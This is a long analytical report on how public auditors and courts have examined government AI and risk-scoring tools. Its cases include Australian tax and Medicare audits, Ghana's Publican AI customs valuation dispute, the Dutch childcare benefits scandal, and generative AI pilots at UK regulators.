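Agencies do not always carry out binding duties. Van der Heijden found that New Zealand's duty of regulatory stewardship was too broad to set a minimum standard for departments, and that they applied it unevenly. The same could happen with a law that required "meaningful" human oversight of AI without defining the term. Australia will soon have to choose whether to define such duties, as its government is, according to Simmons & Simmons, developing a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies.

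A sensible law would make a few simple duties binding and leave the methods to guidance. It could require each authority to inspect a random sample every year, record why it chose each inspection, and publish the date and result of its last test. These duties would suit hand-written rules as well as any future model, so they would not date quickly. The sample size could depend on trade volume, to avoid overburdening small services. An auditor can easily check whether an authority carried out 2,000 random inspections, but would struggle to prove that its human oversight was not meaningful.

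## Reports by public auditors

Rules on government AI have little effect if nobody checks whether agencies follow them. Public auditors check this for parliaments, and inspectors general check it within US departments. Both can demand internal emails, model records, test results and staff interviews, which researchers can only request.

The Australian National Audit Office examined a system that the federal health department used to detect fraud by doctors and others who bill Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The department declined to hand over some records voluntarily, citing privacy law, secrecy rules and confidentiality clauses in its contracts. It agreed to provide them after the Auditor-General issued a formal notice under audit law in November 2025. The office published its report in September 2026.

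Auditors can also test a system themselves. FedScoop describes an audit of access controls at US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) in which the inspector general's staff interviewed officials, observed their work and ran penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in). Similar tests could show who can change a risk score or, as in Madagascar, choose which inspector receives a declaration.

These audits are expensive, so auditors can examine only a few agencies in depth. The Medicare audit cost about A$337,000, and an earlier audit of the Australian tax office cost A$893,000. Auditors may also have to withhold some findings from the public. The US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general released a redacted version of *Customs and Border Protection's detection capabilities at United States ports of entry* (2025), which warned that customs risked missing contraband.

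### What the auditors examined

*Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) covers how the tax office managed AI from July 2022 to June 2024. The ANAO looked more closely at 14 models introduced between July 2023 and May 2024, and at others that check claims for work-related expenses. Its staff read emails and other records, met officials, walked through the systems and analysed selected models. The ANAO found that the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) had "partly effective" arrangements in each of the three areas it examined, which were governing AI, building and introducing models, and monitoring them. The ATO (2025) welcomed the report and agreed to all seven recommendations.

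The Medicare audit covered similar questions, and also whether the health department was managing the risks of AI that doctors use to prepare their claims. The department's fraud-detection system has six models, one of which used AI from July 2024 to December 2025. The ANAO rated the department's general arrangements for AI "largely effective" and those for checking health providers "partly effective". The department agreed to all three recommendations.

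Dutch auditors began by testing individual algorithms. *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government* describes the framework they developed in 2021, which sets requirements for governance, privacy, the model and its data, and general IT controls. The auditors then applied it to nine algorithms, ranging from one that finds the right address for a traffic fine to others that partly automate decisions on benefits. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that only three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

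The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that 70 government organisations listed 433 AI systems they were using or had used. Of these, 167 were experiments and 120 were in regular use, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The count covers far more tools than the court's 2022 tests but gives weaker evidence about each one, because the organisations described their own systems.

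In January 2025, the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reported on whether the department had developed AI policies and put them into effect. The auditors gave DHS credit for issuing guidance, appointing a chief AI officer and setting up a task force, but considered these steps insufficient. DHS accepted all 20 recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use*. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which is part of DHS, manages over half of the AI systems on the department's list, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CBP, Johns Hopkins Leaders Tout Operational Advances in AI*. DHS also runs airport security and immigration enforcement, so its failings may not all apply to customs.

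### Incomplete lists of tools

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) had a list of its 43 models that gave their names and when they ran, but not their purpose, data, cost, performance or degree of automation. When the Australian National Audit Office asked, the ATO said that 13 of the models took some automated action and that seven of these selected cases for compliance work. The ATO says that a person always makes the decisions that affect taxpayers, but these seven models still influence whom it examines.

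The ATO's list of its AI uses was also incomplete, and an agency without a full list can unintentionally mislead its auditors. In September 2024 the ATO told its auditors that its only uses of AI were its models, a few approved generative tools, and its website and call-centre systems. A month later it told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI to process 36 million documents. In January 2025 it added that it still used commercial software containing AI for similar work.

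AI inventories can also include tools that are not AI. In 2024 GAO found that DHS did not verify its AI inventory, and that one of the two cybersecurity tools on it was not AI. A year later, the department's inspector general found that DHS still had no formal process for validating what its agencies reported, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*.

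Organisations may not publish their internal lists of AI systems, even when those lists are complete. Dutch organisations had published only 5% of their systems, about 22 of the 433, in the national Algorithm Register. In New South Wales, all ten agencies whose AI use state auditors examined keep a register, but only four record the AI they have formally assessed. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* cites this finding from the Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026).

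### No named owner

At the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), it was not always clear who was accountable for a particular model. The ATO set up a data ethics panel in November 2021 to deal with difficult cases, but the panel had not met by April 2024. For two of the 14 new models, the same person could write the software and put it into use without independent approval.

The health department finalised its description of who was responsible for the Medicare system in January 2026, a month after it stopped using the AI model. Its cyber security teams did not know the system was running. Testing the model's predictions would not have revealed either problem.

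### Missing risk assessments

The Australian Taxation Office had not completed an ethics assessment for 74% of its AI models, although its own rules required one. Dutch organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half their systems. They classified most systems as "minimal risk", and the Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that they had an incentive to do so because high-risk systems will have to meet extra requirements under EU law. Van Noordt (2024), presenting the Dutch findings, quotes an organisation that had rated its tools informally and expected to "have to reclassify some systems" after the actual assessment.

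In November 2024 the health department completed a short initial assessment of the Medicare system and rated it low-risk, so the department never had to answer the longer questionnaire on legal risk, privacy and the suitability of the data. In May 2026 a draft privacy assessment identified high-risk factors because the system used personal information to profile people or predict their behaviour. All 55 uses of AI that the department had registered by April 2026 also had a low rating. As a simple safeguard, someone outside the project could complete the full questionnaire for a random sample of tools rated low-risk.

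Agencies can also leave assessments of their AI tools unfinished. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) examined whether its model for expenses claims was biased against men, who made up a disproportionate share of those audited. It concluded that the model had no inherent bias because men claim larger amounts. That may be right, but the ATO could test it by comparing men and women with similar claims. The ATO also examined whether the model selected more people who prepare their own returns, but did not decide whether this was a problem. According to Cyber Daily, auditors found that another tax agency, Revenue NSW, had incomplete risk ratings for the AI and automation used in fines and debt collection.

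### No measures of performance after launch

Of the 14 new models at the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), only one had technical performance measures, and the ATO gave no evidence that it tracked any model's effect on revenue, risk or staff hours. All 14 had been in use for less than a year, so some evaluations might have come later. Ten were built to find patterns in unlabelled data, and the ATO said measures for such models were difficult to develop. It could still have compared the results of reviews of flagged taxpayers with those of a random group.

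The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) reported "strike rates" of 97.86% and 99.60% for two older models that select expenses claims for review. A strike rate is a form of hit rate that measures the share of completed reviews that led to a change in at least one claim. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found that the ATO's regular reports did not compare these figures with results from before it introduced the models. The models add little if staff would have changed a claim in 90% of returns chosen at random, but a great deal if they would have done so in only 10%. Like any hit rate, these figures also leave out the size of each correction and the false claims that the models miss.

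Dutch organisations could not tell how 35% of the systems they were using performed against expectations, sometimes because they had never set a goal. They said that 82 of the 141 systems they had stopped using had performed as well as expected or better. They stopped using some systems for reasons other than performance, such as a lack of staff to develop them further.

Long experience with AI does not guarantee effective monitoring. IP Australia, which grants patents, has used AI to help its examiners since 2018. In *Artificial Intelligence Use in IP Australia* (2026), the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) rated this use "largely effective" overall but found monitoring only "partly effective". The agency had evidence from staff that the tools improved quality and efficiency, but few figures on how much.

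### Weak control over suppliers

DHS relied partly on AI vendors' assessments of their own products, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. This is a poor basis for oversight because vendors have a financial interest in favorable results.

The Australian Taxation Office had not recorded which versions of outside software it used to develop one of its models. If an update to that software changed the results, staff might be unable to reproduce an earlier score. A review at the health department in June 2026 found "significant" use of AI by its vendors, consultants and grant recipients, and breaches by outside providers had already exposed personal and health information. An agency that examines only its own tools would overlook AI use by these outside parties.

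The health department also cited contract confidentiality when it withheld records from the ANAO. An auditor with legal powers can overcome that objection, but audit rights in the contract would avoid the delay.

### Which recommendations agencies carried out

Agencies usually agree to audit recommendations, so agreement alone is weak evidence that they will act on them. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) expected to finish a register of its models by March 2025, an AI policy by December 2025 and a common system for monitoring models by December 2026. The policy was already a year behind schedule. The Australian National Audit Office's *Data governance in the Australian Taxation Office* describes a further audit only as something the audit office "could" do.

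The Dutch cabinet acknowledged in August 2025 that progress in registering AI systems was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025). The US Government Accountability Office lists as open its recommendation that the Department of Homeland Security verify its inventory.

An agency can also close an audit recommendation without making a lasting change. In an audit from 2020–21, the ANAO recommended that the Australian health department work out the cost of its compliance work so that it could compare spending with results. The department built a costing tool and closed the recommendation in June 2021. By April 2026 it was not actively maintaining the tool and had never calculated the cost of the Medicare fraud system. Auditors should therefore return after a few years to check whether an agency still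 uses what it built.

CBP's access controls are a better example. Officials revoked all the excessive privileges auditors had identified, then ran a scan and found no similar faults. The fix was narrow and the scan could confirm it, whereas a recommendation to "improve governance" is much harder to verify.

### Procedures and results

Most of these findings concern procedures, such as whether an agency had a policy, had assigned an owner or had completed a form. A model can meet every such requirement and still miss most fraud, or it may work well even though its developers kept poor records.

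Unlike most audits, the Medicare audit published a table of the department's own data on its models. The table covers August 2023 to August 2025 and combines two versions of the sixth model.

| Model | Cases flagged | Cases reviewed | Flags confirmed | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (AI) | 597 | 82 | 18 | 22% |
| 2 | 990 | 119 | 12 | 10% |
| 3 | 600 | 287 | 251 | 87% |
| 4 | 675 | 272 | 16 | 6% |
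| 5 | 1,016 | 345 | 158 | 46% |
| 6 | 942 | 214 | 104 | 49% |

The department calls the last column the "true positive rate", which statisticians normally use to mean recall. It warned against comparing the models because they are designed to detect different behaviour, some of which is harder to recognise in billing data. About 80% of the providers the AI model identified did not appear in the other models' results.

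In December 2025 the department replaced the AI model with a simpler statistical one. The department said that the AI model produced more cases than staff could review, and that the new one let them control the number. The table only partly supports this explanation. The AI model flagged the fewest cases of the six, although it started in July 2024 and so may have had less time to flag them. Staff reviewed only 27% of all flags, which suggests that the shortage of review capacity affected the whole system. If the 82 reviewed cases were typical of the AI model's flags, staff would have confirmed about 113 of the other 515.

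The new model may still have been the better choice, but the department did not compare the two models' results or weigh the costs and benefits of the change. Dutch auditors noted a similar risk when the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets. Staff had to do more by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

Figures cited by the ANAO also allow a rough estimate of recall, measured here as the share of lost money that the department tries to reclaim. In 2024–25 the department demanded about A$44.7 million from providers in Medicare cases, which is about 1.5% to 3% of the A$1.5 to 3 billion that an independent review in 2023 estimated non-compliance had cost. Eight cases that came partly from the AI model involved an estimated A$5.3 million, but the department had recovered none of it by February 2026.

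Customs audits in India come closer to measuring results because the auditors re-examine individual declarations. India's Risk Management System assesses declarations through a series of automated steps. For the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Report No. 30 of 2022*, auditors chose 32 of the 70 customs offices and examined import and export declarations. In a press release on another audit, reposted by TaxGuru, the auditors reported that the system had cleared a few imports that did not meet the required conditions. They also found 86 cases in which customs had charged too little duty, putting 233 crore (2.33 billion) rupees at risk.

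A missing check can cost more than a bad prediction. TaxGuru's *CAG's Compliance Audit Report on Customs Presented in Parliament* (2025) describes 736 crore rupees in tax refunds to ineligible businesses, made because the customs IT system lacked proper validation checks. A written rule that compares each claim with a list of eligible businesses can prevent this without a predictive model.

The next year's report contained 106 findings worth 667 crore rupees. The ministries accepted 104 of them and had recovered 21 crore, about 3% of the total, according to *CAG's Audit Report on Customs Presented in Parliament* (Comptroller and Auditor General of India, 2026). They may recover more, because officials had also begun formal proceedings.

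These sums show that the errors matter, but not how often the risk system fails. Estimating the failure rate would require a random sample of declarations and the number examined.

EU auditors have focused on whether national checks are adequate. The European Court of Auditors warned in 2021 that dishonest importers can choose entry points with weaker controls, according to VATupdate's *Customs controls in the EU* (2021). Wahl's *Simplified EU Customs Procedures Vulnerable to VAT Fraud* (2025) reports that in 2025 the court examined simplified import procedures, including one for low-value online purchases, and found gaps in EU law and serious shortcomings in member states' checks. Goods worth €260 billion entered the EU under these procedures from 2021 to 2023, according to VATupdate's *EU auditors warn simplified customs procedures insufficient to combat VAT fraud effectively* (2025). That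 figure is the value of the goods at risk, not an estimate of fraud.

The ANAO has answered the criticism that it audits procedures rather than results. In its report on the ATO, the Auditor-General calls governance a "first step" and says that the ANAO will keep focusing on it while it develops the skills to test AI tools more deeply. This order is reasonable because an auditor cannot measure a model's errors if the agency has not kept the model's scores and the inspection results. But an audit office that never examined results would reward agencies for good paperwork.

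Customs auditors face a further difficulty because they usually arrive months after the goods have left the port. They can still check a tariff code or an invoice, but they depend on customs' own random inspections to know what was in the container. They can, however, verify that officers drew the sample fairly and opened every shipment in it. In the running example, suppose officers draw 500 of the 9,500 released declarations, inspect 470 and find 5 false ones. Estimated recall is then about 50%. If the 30 they skipped included 3 more false declarations, the estimate would fall to 40%, so an auditor should ask why officers skipped each one.

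## Case reports: when a score or AI valuation becomes the decision

Auditors usually examine a tool after an agency has used it for years. Official orders, news coverage and public inquiries can show much sooner what happens to people when an agency treats a tool's output as its decision. These sources are poor evidence of how often this happens, because cases that go badly get most of the attention. In Ghana, customs officers had orders not to value imports below an AI system's figure. In the Netherlands, officials checking benefit claims that a model had scored as risky did not know the reasons for the scores.

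### Ghana's order to customs officers

In November 2025, Ghana's parliament approved an agreement between the Ghana Revenue Authority (GRA), which collects the country's taxes and duties, and Truedare Investment Limited (Okine, *Parliament approves GRA-Truedare deal to digitise customs tracking*, 2025). Truedare's system, Publican AI, compares import declarations with prices and trade records from elsewhere. According to the Ghanaian Times' *AI trade analytics rollout to boost customs revenue by 45%*, the supplier is based in Cyprus, and the GRA expected the system to cut assessment time from two hours to five minutes.

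After a pilot in February 2026, the GRA made the system mandatory for all imports from 12 March. GhanaWeb's *GRA orders mandatory use of Publican AI system for all import clearances* (2026) sets out the directive's main terms:

- Officers had to use the system's data, risk assessments and decisions as the primary basis for their own.
- They could not value goods below the system's figure. If an officer's value was equal or higher, it applied instead.
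- Importers could appeal only to a new secretariat, in writing and with documents.
- Officers who did not use the system as their main tool could face discipline.

Officers could therefore override the system's value only with a higher one. Automation bias hardly mattered, because even officers who knew the value was too high had to apply it.

On 16 March the GRA issued a second directive that redefined the system as a decision aid and restored the valuation methods in Ghana's Customs Act. The strict rule had formally been in force for less than a week. But four weeks later, according to Graphic Online's *Freight forwarders protest GRA valuation system with nationwide strike* (2026), traders complained that officers still had no clear procedure for weighing the system's values against their own judgement.

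MyJoyOnline's *Publican AI system doesn't determine values, it flags suspicious transactions* reports a 10 April interview in which the GRA's head, Anthony Sarpong, explained the system. For a product such as rice, the system finds the highest and lowest prices in current global data. It accepts a declared price inside that range and flags a lower one for an officer, who decides the value. An importer who negotiated an unusually good deal can send proof.

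In June, customs officials went a little further, saying in Nunoo's *GRA says Publican AI boosting revenue mobilisation, trade compliance* (2026) that the system also analyses bank transfers, trade documents and past customs records, and can sometimes supply a value that is "reasonable for duty assessment". This is compatible with the earlier account because the software can suggest a value, and the officers' instructions determine whether that value is binding.

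A price range also misses some fraud and flags some honest declarations. Suppose rice sells for $400 to $700 a tonne, depending on quality. An importer who paid $650 could declare $410 and pass. Another who bought a slightly damaged cargo for $350 and declared that price would face questions.

### World trade rules on customs value

Ghana's Customs Act follows the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Customs Valuation. Customs must start with the transaction value, the price the buyer paid or owes for the goods. It can reject that price only on specific grounds, such as signs of a false invoice, missing documents, or a relationship between buyer and seller that affected the price.

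Under a separate WTO decision on doubtful prices, customs first asks the importer for an explanation. If it still has reasonable doubts, it must tell the importer why and allow time for a reply. It then gives its final decision and the grounds in writing.

Customs can use the other five methods only after rejecting the price. The lawyer Francis Timore Boi describes these methods in an article for Modern Ghana. Customs has to try them in order, although the importer may ask for the fifth before the fourth. The table shows how all six apply to a case from an opinion article on MyJoyOnline, in which an importer buys a 2025 Mercedes sports SUV for $12,000 at an American auction.

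| Method | Basis of the value | What it means for the car |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transaction value | The price paid or payable, with set adjustments | $12,000 |
| 2. Identical goods | The price of the same goods from the same country, exported at about the same time | Another car of the same model and condition |
| 3. Similar goods | The price of comparable goods from the same country | A rival's SUV with similar features |
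| 4. Deductive value | The resale price in the importing country, less profit, transport and taxes | What such cars sell for in Ghana, less these costs |
| 5. Computed value | The cost of production plus profit and expenses | The maker's costs, which customs can rarely obtain |
| 6. Fallback | Reasonable means that respect the agreement | A more flexible use of the earlier methods, such as an older sale |

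Under the fourth method, customs starts from the price at which the largest quantity sells. If traders sell 500 units at 1,000 cedis, 600 at 800 and 400 at 600, customs starts from 800 cedis.

If customs finds several valid prices under the second or third method, it must use the lowest. The WTO agreement also bans minimum values, fictitious values and any system that picks the higher of two alternatives. Freight forwarders argued on 30 March that the GRA's directive broke the same ban in section 68(3) of Ghana's Customs Act, according to GhanaWeb's *Review Publican AI system at the ports* (2026). Their argument is strong against the first directive. The WTO ban appears in the rules for the fallback method, but none of the other five methods allows an automatic minimum either.

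### A query or a floor

Suppose the lowest price in the system for this model is $30,000, and the duty is 20% of the value. Customs has recently accepted prices of $24,000 and $28,000 for two similar cars but has no record of an identical one. This example leaves out shipping costs.

If the system only raises a query, the officer asks for the auction contract and the bank transfer, and checks the car for flood damage or high mileage that could explain the price. If the documents support the price, the value is $12,000. If they do not, and the importer's reply does not resolve the doubt, the officer values the car by comparing it with similar cars and uses the lower of the two prices. If the system sets a floor, the value cannot go below $30,000, whatever the officer finds.

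| What happened | Duty if the system raises a query | Duty if the system sets a floor |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer paid $12,000 and can prove it | $2,400 | $6,000 |
| The buyer paid $12,000 but has lost the records | $4,800 | $6,000 |
| The buyer paid $35,000, and the officer finds the bank transfer | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| The buyer paid $35,000, and the officer accepts forged papers | $2,400 | $6,000 |

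The last row is the strongest case for a floor, because the floor recovers $3,600 from a fraud that the officer missed or took a bribe to ignore. In the first row, however, the floor takes the same $3,600 from an honest buyer, and customs records the same gain. Whether a floor does more good than harm therefore depends on how many of the low prices are genuine, which can't be determined from revenue figures.

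Ghana's government had reason to worry about dishonest officers. A review found that the country had lost more than GH¢11 billion over five years, and Sarpong blamed much of the loss on collusion among shipping staff, customs officers and importers, according to News Ghana's *AGI and GRA Meet Over Publican AI as Port Dispute Intensifies* (2026). The bribery at Madagascar's main port shows that such schemes can be costly. Requiring a second officer to approve every unusually low price would also make bribery harder, and honest importers could still get their prices accepted.

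### Complaints and the April agreement

Freight forwarders and traders complained of excessive duties, delays and rising demurrage, the charge for leaving containers at a port too long. They said the new secretariat had no published procedure or deadlines for appeals. They also wanted a policy for used goods. These are especially difficult for a system that compares prices, because two cars of the same model and year can differ greatly in condition.

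The GRA attributed some delays to wrong tariff codes, which importers and their agents had recently become responsible for entering themselves. A wrong code makes the system compare the goods with the wrong product. Graphic Online's *Customs AI rakes in millions a day* reports that the GRA decided to let officers correct the codes if the importer agreed. MyJoyOnline's *GRA admits trader outreach on Publican AI may not have reached grassroots* reports that a GRA official later acknowledged that consultation before the launch had probably not reached individual traders.

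In mid-April the traders' coalition called a three-day strike, then suspended it after meeting the deputy finance minister and the GRA on 16 April. Rainbow Radio Online's *Publican AI System* (2026) reports that the government agreed to restore the earlier appeals process, resolve every dispute within 24 hours and expand the appeals committee from six members to twelve. The government refused to suspend the system or disclose the contract and technical details, but said trade leaders could question the system's operators.

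Unlike some other business groups, the Association of Ghana Industries, which represents manufacturers, backed the system after a demonstration, according to Graphic Online's *AGI throws weight behind customs AI valuation system*. Some manufacturers may benefit if importers of competing goods pay more duty, though many manufacturers also import materials.

By August the Importers and Exporters Association of Ghana also supported the system, with conditions. In Nunoo's *Publican AI increases assessed customs collections by $300m* (2026), the association said valuation had become more consistent between officers, but it still reported slow dispute resolution and changing duties for similar consignments, four months after the government promised decisions within 24 hours. It asked for a stronger appeals process with deadlines and for regular reports on the system's performance.

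### What the revenue figures show

The importers' association quoted figures from the government's mid-year budget review. Between the pilot and 17 July, the system analysed about 366,000 declarations and flagged about 24% of them, or roughly 88,000. Customs assessed over $300 million (17.5%) more duty than the importers' own values would have produced. If all of the extra duty came from flagged declarations, it averaged about $3,400 per flagged declaration.

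These figures cover the duty that customs assessed, which may be more than it kept after appeals. They also leave out how many flagged prices officers eventually accepted, which would be the best test of the March policy change. If officers almost never accepted a price below the system's range, the bottom of that range would still be a minimum price in practice, regardless of what the second directive said.

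The increase was 25.7% in March, which implies about 16% for the other months combined. Importers may have begun to declare honest prices, which would be a success. Some may have learned which false prices the system accepts, or officers may have accepted more low prices after the rules changed. Customs could distinguish these explanations by checking a random sample of the declarations that the system had passed.

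Officials have also given widely varying figures for total customs revenue. The finance minister, Cassiel Ato Forson, told parliament in July that monthly revenue had risen by about 17% (MyJoyOnline, 2026). Sarpong said that it had reached GH¢6.1 billion in July, up from an earlier average of about GH¢4 billion, an increase of over 50% (MyJoyOnline, 2026). In September he said that it had risen from about $350 million a month to more than $450 million, an increase of 29% (Graphic Online, *AI boosts customs revenue by $100m monthly*, 2026).

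Customs revenue was already growing before the system arrived. Modern Ghana's *My Third True Dare*, an article by a critic of the contract, puts it at GH¢56 billion in 2025, with a historical growth rate of about 22% a year. At that rate, an average month in 2026 would have brought in about GH¢5.7 billion without the system. July's revenue was only about 7% higher, and that difference could reflect one unusually good month.

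The article gives the 2026 target as GH¢67.54 billion. In late November customs was still GH¢14.35 billion short of its target for the year, according to allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026). If the target had not changed, customs had collected about GH¢53.2 billion. That averages GH¢4.9 billion a month if the count ran to late November, or GH¢5.3 billion if it stopped at the end of October. Both averages are above the 2025 figure of GH¢4.7 billion but below the trend. Publican AI may still have raised revenue, since changes in trade or the exchange rate could have offset its effect, but the evidence does not support the 40% to 45% gain that the GRA reported from its pilot studies.

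The government's estimate of the original problem also warrants caution. According to Citinewsroom (2026), the government put Ghana's imports for 2020 to 2025 at about $127 billion, of which importers declared $52 billion to customs. Yet the GH¢11 billion in lost revenue is roughly $1 billion at the exchange rate implied by Sarpong's figures, little more than 1% of the undeclared $75 billion. Ordinary duties on that amount would be far higher. Either much of the gap was not evasion or one of the estimates is badly wrong.

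### A contract with a secret price

The government, not importers, pays for the system. Joseph Cudjoe, a former minister and member of parliament, quotes Sarpong as saying that confidentiality prevents him from disclosing the price (MyJoyOnline's *Secrecy in Publican AI customs deal sets dangerous precedent*). The Traders Advocacy Group Ghana filed a right-to-information request for the contract in January 2026, according to News Ghana's *TAGG Raises Red Flags Over GRA–TRUEDARE Contracts, Demands Full Transparency* (2026). *My Third True Dare* says that the group went to court after officials denied it access.

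Cudjoe believes the supplier may receive 13% of the extra revenue. He estimates this share at GH¢3.28 billion to GH¢3.95 billion a year, assuming revenue rises by 45%. The GRA has not confirmed any such share. If revenue rose by 17.5% of the 2025 total, 13% of the increase would be about GH¢1.3 billion.

The payment formula matters even more than the amount. If a supplier earns a share of any additional duty, it profits whenever the system sets values too high, so customs would need someone independent to test those values. A fixed fee would avoid this incentive. The government could publish the formula without revealing anything that helps smugglers.

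The changes so far have come from a second directive and negotiation rather than a court ruling. The GRA still uses the system, and in October 2026 it presented the results to tax officials from other countries at a forum in Jakarta, according to allAfrica.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch Tax and Customs Administration used to pay childcare benefit as well as collect taxes and duties. Parents received the money in advance and had to repay it if they turned out not to qualify. From 2013 the administration used a predictive model to choose which applications officials should check by hand.

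The model learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a risk score between 0 and 1. It was self-learning, meaning it adjusted to new results without a person setting the weight of each factor. Its inputs included family circumstances, income and whether the applicant was a Dutch national.

Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials were not told why an application had scored highly. They could ask a parent for more documents, but could not tell whether the score reflected an inconsistency in the claim or the parent's nationality. Unlike Ghana's customs officers in March, they were free to disagree with the tool, but they had little basis for doing so.

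The benefit depends on lawful residence, which the administration could have checked directly. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the administration had unlawfully kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities and used applicants' nationality to look for organised fraud. In May 2018 the administration's systems still listed about 1.4 million people as dual nationals. The authority fined the administration €2.75 million in December 2021.

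The model was only one cause of the scandal. Many families came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies, which did not depend on the model's scores. The administration also applied an all-or-nothing rule, so a parent who received €9,000 and could not prove they had paid a €200 contribution could have to repay all of it. The highest administrative court accepted this practice until October 2019. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and some lost their homes or fell deeply into debt. A more accurate model would have sent fewer honest parents for review, but those it did send would still have faced the same unfair rule.

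The administration removed nationality from the model's risk assessment in October 2018 and later stopped using the model. After a parliamentary inquiry, the government resigned in January 2021. It promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, although assessing their full losses has taken years. The data protection authority has also coordinated algorithm oversight since 2023. Under the EU's AI Act, tools that assess whether people qualify for public benefits now count as high-risk.

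### What appeals have to do

Both cases show that a right to appeal is of little use to people who do not know what they have to disprove. An importer who learns only that "the system values the car at $30,000" can do little more than repeat the original price. Customs could instead write that $30,000 was the lowest of 14 recent prices for this model and that all 14 cars were undamaged. The importer could then reply with photographs of flood damage. The WTO agreement gives importers the right to a written explanation of how customs determined the value, and customs can provide this without naming the importer's competitors.

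The official who hears the appeal needs the same information and the power to choose a value below the system's. That official should not work towards a revenue target. The WTO agreement also requires a right to appeal to a court without penalty.

#### Limiting harm during a dispute

Delay can make a valid appeal not worth bringing. In the car example, $3,600 of duty is in dispute. If the port charges $40 a day for storage and does not refund it, an importer who wins after 90 days gains nothing. An importer with an even chance of winning would do better to pay the duty if they expected the dispute to last more than 45 days. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that the valuations are right.

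Under the WTO agreement, if customs needs more time to settle a value, the importer can take the goods after providing a guarantee. Here the importer would pay the undisputed $2,400 and guarantee the other $3,600. Customs should still hold goods that may be dangerous or illegal, because money cannot make up for the harm they could cause. For benefits, an agency can delay recovery until it has decided the objection. It may fail to recover some money from people who were not entitled to it, but that usually does less harm than a family losing its home.

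Ghana's 24-hour limit would solve much of the problem if the appeals committee could meet it. There were roughly 88,000 flags in about 24 weeks, so even if importers contested only 2% of them, the committee would receive over 70 disputes a week. A committee that sits twice a week, as Ghana's did in March, cannot decide every dispute within 24 hours. The rules should also state what happens when the committee misses the deadline. Automatically releasing the goods against a guarantee would protect importers without forcing customs to accept the declared price.

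#### Sending corrections back

A refund corrects one case, but the model can repeat the mistake. Suppose an importer pays $7 for a lamp, but the lowest price in the database is $8, so customs raises the value to $8. If the database stores $8 as the accepted price, the next importer who pays $7 will also be flagged, and there will be one more record supporting the higher price. The same can happen with benefits if a parent wins an objection but the training data still marks the claim as incorrect.

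The appeals office should therefore send each outcome to the people responsible for the model and the reference data, along with the original price, the system's range and the final value. If the value changed, the office should also explain why, because the right correction depends on the reason.

| Outcome of the appeal | What the model's owners should do |
|---|---|
| The declared price was genuine | Add it to the reference prices and look for similar cases |
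| The tariff code was wrong | Correct the code and compare the price again, without recording fraud |
| The declared price was false | Record a confirmed breach and the evidence for it |
| The parties settled without a finding | Mark the true price as unknown |

Appeals are a biased sample of mistakes, because people with money, good records and professional advice are more likely to bring them. Suppose customs raises the values declared by 1,000 importers, 50 appeal and 30 win. The 60% success rate does not show how many of the other 950 increases were wrong. If an independent team checks 100 of those at random and finds that 20 of the declared prices were genuine, about 190 importers who never appealed were probably overcharged. The team should then search the remaining files for the same errors and offer refunds.

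Nobody appeals against a price that is too low, so a model that learned only from successful appeals would gradually lower its price ranges and let more fraud through. Its owners also need the results of random checks to correct for this.

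## Case reports: generative AI inside regulators and customs services

Regulators now use generative AI to summarise files, examine websites and draft documents. A false sentence can go unnoticed in an otherwise accurate page, whereas the systems in Ghana and the Netherlands each produced a number that someone could compare with an invoice or a family's records. Most accounts of this work come from the agencies, which want to present it well, or from unnamed staff, who may be unhappier with a tool than colleagues who did not speak to journalists.

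### Four UK regulators

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the UK's competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications regulators. In June 2026, it summarised what the four regulators had learned from six joint sessions over the previous year (DRCF, 2026). All four have given their staff general AI tools and are also testing or using more specialised ones.

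One regulator, which the summary does not name, uses a language model to process internal forms and attachments. As in Korea's pilot service for valuation questions, software retrieves documents and adds them to the model's prompt (the instructions it receives), and the model answers from them. The regulators found that this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, reduces errors but cannot eliminate them. For example, the search may miss the relevant document, or the model may misread a passage.

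The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has built an AI agent that goes through online purchases by itself, as a customer would, and records what appears on screen. The CMA uses it to look for practices such as drip pricing, where a shop advertises a low price and adds compulsory fees before checkout. As a result, the CMA has opened investigations into eight businesses and sent advisory letters to 100 others.

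This is the most concrete result in the DRCF's summary, but it is a count of the CMA's actions and doesn't show how often the agent was right. The CMA could estimate the agent's hit rate and recall by having staff manually repeat a random sample of the agent's visits, including visits where it found nothing.

The Financial Conduct Authority ran a short pilot in which language models audited websites for "sludge", meaning design that makes it hard to do something such as cancel a subscription. The models played different kinds of consumer and completed many audits quickly. But they misread some web pages and needed carefully worded prompts to give consistent results, so people still had to review the models' findings.

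Several of the regulators have developed a test to decide whether a tool is ready for wider use. Staff write questions, gather the source documents and prepare reference answers. They then compare the model's output with the reference answers on accuracy, substance and style, including how it cites sources. The model passes if it meets a set threshold. Staff also try each finished prompt on a second set of documents, in case it works only on the first. Risk assessments, data protection safeguards and security controls also apply.

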